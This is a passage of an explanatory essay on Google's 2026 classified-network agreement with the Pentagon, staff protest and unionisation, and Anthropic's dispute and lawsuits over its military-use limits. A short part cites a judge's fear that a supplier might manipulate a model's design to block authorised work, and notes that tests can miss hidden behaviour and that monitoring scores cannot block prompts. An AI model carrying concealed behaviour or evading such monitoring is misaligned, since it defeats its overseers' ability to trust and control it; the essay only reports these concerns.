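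Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, which lets it send requests to the model and receive answers. A provider can scan an ordinary customer's requests for misuse. Turner doubts that Google can do so here, because classified systems have to be isolated from the commercial cloud, and guesses that the model runs on servers inside the military's own network. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility into how it's being deployed", in an interview quoted by Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Google answered that it follows a consistent process for "reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes compliance with its AI Principles and acceptable-use policies. This answer describes a check at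 the start of a contract but does not explain how Google would discover a harmful use later.

Turner had tried to fill this gap before the agreement. His 25-page proposal combined his two standards, on the use of force and on AI profiling, with a review body to advise on contracts. Google's chief scientist would appoint the body, and the cloud division would hold two of its seven seats. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Management could overrule its advice, but would have to disclose doing so in a yearly report to AI staff. The proposal also provided for audits that would preserve military secrecy.

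Hassabis passed the document to senior policy staff. More junior colleagues reviewed it first, but the senior staff never gave an assessment, Turner wrote. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms. Google would then have had to choose between its limits and the contract, and Turner thinks it should have given up the contract.

### The staff letter and management's reply

On the day of the amendment, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Refusing all classified work is the most direct way to address unseen uses, but it would also stop Google from helping to defend a classified network against hackers. Turner thought the letter set the limit in the wrong place, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

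About a thousand people had signed by early May, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. That was about a quarter of the number who signed the Maven petition. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. The researcher said that the company had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it, and that many did not know it existed. Turner learned of it at 11.45 pm from a Signal group chat.

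### The union campaign

Google DeepMind's UK staff began to organise in February 2025, when Google removed the pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for about 1,000 employees. They wanted Google to restore the ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds, as Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* reported.

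Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reported the campaign's most quoted number, a vote of 98 per cent in favour, but only CWU members voted. Fortune (2026) reported that there had been no vote among DeepMind's employees in general. The result therefore shows that the union's own members were united, but it is little evidence of their colleagues' views.

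*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", but agreed to talks through a public mediation body. The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official said that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff on both sides.

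The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December 2026, when Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that it would cover 1,200 staff. Management's legal position is that staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts they work on. If that is right, staff could win the vote and still have no formal say over the Pentagon agreement.

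### The resignations and the 2018 weapons pledge

Four employees have publicly linked their resignations to Google's military work. Turner left on 9 June 2026. Days later the press reported René Mayrhofer's departure. Business Today (2026) described him as Google's director for Android platform security, while TechSpot described him as a principal software engineer and self-described pacifist. In a farewell note titled "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", Mayrhofer called leaving "unavoidable" and also criticised the company for abandoning its carbon goals.

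Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch objected that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus. She used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after news of the Pentagon agreement.

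Liguori spoke out despite a contract that barred her from criticising Google for life. Other staff told the BBC that such terms made them afraid to speak, so more employees may be opposed than have said so publicly. After employees challenged the clause in November, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). By December the company was looking at amending existing contracts too, Steinhorn reported.

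Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August. Like Hassabis and DeepMind, he had signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he signed a court brief backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner asked him to use his influence to stop Google's own agreement, and guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. When Dean left, Turner credited him with honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public evidence ties his departure to the agreement.

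Turner argues that the agreement appears to break the pledge, because Google has given up the power to restrict autonomous weapons while supplying a military that wants them. A signatory could reply that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, which is reasonable as long as no autonomous weapon is known to rely on Gemini. But the signatories promised to stay out of work on such weapons, and under the agreement's terms they may be unable to tell whether they have kept that promise.

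### Why protest ended a contract in 2018 but not in 2026

The Maven protesters asked Google for a fairly small concession, which was to let a small contract lapse when it ended. To satisfy its staff in 2026, Google would have had to refuse terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. Google's managers also knew that Palantir had taken over the Maven work after Google withdrew. That work has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

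Staff had also lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. Secrecy made organising harder still, because the 2026 protesters would never see the uses they were arguing about. In 2018 employees could argue about a known task, and Google told Gizmodo that Maven used non-classified images, according to Fortune.

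The missing pledge probably explains less. Staff defeated Maven before the AI Principles existed, so they did not need a written rule to win. The 2018 list would not clearly have barred the April agreement either, since a general-purpose model has no principal purpose. But if the weapons clause had still been in place, Google would have had to explain how it could promise not to build weapons technology and also accept "any lawful government purpose". Under the balancing test, it could sign without explaining this.

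The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after staff protests, and that employees' support for Anthropic in court had added to their doubts. The union's organisers believe they could put more pressure on Google because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. They have raised the possibility of research strikes. So far Google has faced only four public resignations, over five months.

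## The AI industry's turn to defence work

Google was one of the last large American AI companies to loosen its public limits on military work. By February 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to defence customers, though Anthropic kept two written limits. In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off for refusing to drop them. The company's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of whether one supplier can keep such limits on its own.

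### The companies that moved before Google

The Intercept (2024) reported that until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version still told customers not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, OpenAI said it wanted the page to be clearer and was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Decoder noted that a spokesperson would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

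OpenAI's old rule was stricter than Google's, which had always allowed military work outside weapons. When OpenAI deleted the rule, its policy became roughly as permissive as Google's. Google went further a year later by removing its own weapons clause, although the two texts had different purposes, since OpenAI was telling customers what they could do and Google was describing what it would build.

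On 4 November 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, allowed US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose terms otherwise barred military use. Three days later Anthropic and the defence software company Palantir said they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. On 4 December OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker, said they would work together on defending against drones.

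These dates fit the argument that competition pushed Google into changing its principles, but companies could compete for Pentagon work in 2025 without giving up every limit. Anthropic won the same Pentagon contract as Google that July, even though its terms prohibited two uses of Claude. The Pentagon had also granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, with those prohibitions in place. This suggests that Google could have kept some of its limits, though not necessarily its whole 2018 list, which was broader than Anthropic's.

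### The January 2026 memo

The Pentagon stopped accepting such limits on 9 January 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

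Hegseth's main reason was speed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", in which a model does not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and ordered work on AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). Defense One (2026) explained that, under the new contract language, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

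### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was willing to do military work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In late 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

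Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

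Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. In its March injunction, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) said that Congress had created the designation to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had never before applied it to a domestic company.

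### The argument for leaving decisions to the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued that the president and the American people should make those decisions, not "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander cannot easily plan operations that depend on a tool whose maker might object. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit.

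Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a more moderate case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch suppliers. It is a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in a customer-service chatbot, which Hegseth's announcement would have done. The appeal to democracy also depends on elected legislators having decided what is lawful. Where Congress has passed no law, as with autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" mostly leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

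### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The government had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). It has won one case and is losing the other.

In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She cited an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, which said, "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that an official who believed Anthropic was a saboteur would have written this. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026),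 but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work.

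The judges differed partly over how much a supplier can control. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might do at the design stage. His concern has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. On that view, the Pentagon runs the same risk of hidden behaviour with the suppliers that accepted its terms, and Anthropic differs from them only in that the Pentagon distrusts it.

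On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. Morse based this on the full court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

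### What the refusal cost, and who supported it

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in total revenue in 2026. A company suing over harm has reason to estimate high, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. The recorded losses are smaller. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One business partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying.

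The government did not completely cut its ties with Anthropic either. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports that Lin cited. A supplier with a less useful model might not have been able to rebuild the relationship.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned the California court that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Microsoft, TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also backed Anthropic in court. The associations' members had their own interest in the case, since the government could use the same powers against them. The Washington court's docket lists only one outside brief supporting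 the Pentagon, from Thayer.

This support did not extend to turning down the work. Microsoft itself signed an agreement with the Pentagon in May.

### The terms other suppliers accepted

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems in February, days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That protection could therefore weaken if the Pentagon relaxes its policy. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked.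 He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI did obtain firmer wording than Google reportedly did.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes Anthropic's absence to the dispute over its restrictions.

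The industry's agreement was narrower than the number eight suggests, because only a few of the eight companies had developed a leading model and once published limits on its military use. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Oracle and Amazon mainly sell computing capacity, and Reflection, as Warren pointed out, had not yet released a model to the public. Outsiders cannot properly compare the companies' terms because the Pentagon has not released the contracts. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also cited press reports that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to give way. The Pentagon said their purpose was to avoid depending on any one supplier.

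### Claude in the Maven system

A supplier that keeps its limits may still be unable to tell whether the customer respects them. The Pentagon's CDAO said in July 2025 that it was making commercial AI models available inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban, when the military still had six months to stop using Claude. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time.

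One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it. Press accounts blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but they did not show that Claude helped choose the school. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

Amodei's ignorance is plausible because Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. The version of Claude built for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything. The two limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to observe them.

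Asking about military use was also risky for AI companies. Michael called Anthropic hostile partly because an executive had asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A written prohibition still has value. It gives the supplier grounds to complain or leave if a breach comes to light, and it may deter officials who prefer to honour their contracts. But even with its weapons clause in place, Google could not have promised the public that nobody on a classified network used Gemini for targeting.

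### How far competition explains the change

When Anthropic refused, OpenAI and xAI were ready to supply the military with advanced AI at once. This supports half of the competition argument, in that Hassabis was probably right that Google could not have kept such technology from the Pentagon by refusing on its own.

The other half of the claim is that a company has to drop its limits to keep doing business with the government. That has been true of the Pentagon only since January 2026. Google removed its list eleven months before Hegseth's memo and a year before the government punished anyone for refusing. Fear of being punished like Anthropic may help explain why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in April 2026, but it cannot explain why Google removed the list in February 2025, unless its managers foresaw the punishment.

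The worst of what happened to Anthropic was Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from dealing with it at all. That also went beyond competition, since a company that loses a contract to a rival can still sell to everyone else. If the courts finally rule out such bans, refusal will mean losing defence contracts and little more, which Google could afford more easily than most companies.

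One case does not show what would happen to another supplier. Lin found that the government was reacting to Amodei's public criticism, so a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Anthropic was also alone. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits in February 2026, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, rely largely on xAI or try to compel several companies at once, and nobody knows which it would have chosen.

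### Rules that would bind every supplier

A law against particular uses would bind Google's competitors too, and would answer Hegseth's objection that executives should not make these decisions. Congress has not passed one. According to Axios, it had stalled on military AI when Google signed its agreement in April. In her July letter, Warren could only ask for information.

The main rule on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's own directive, which the executive branch can rewrite without Congress. In a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In the same memorandum, he told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. This puts pressure on every supplier to accept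 the government's terms.
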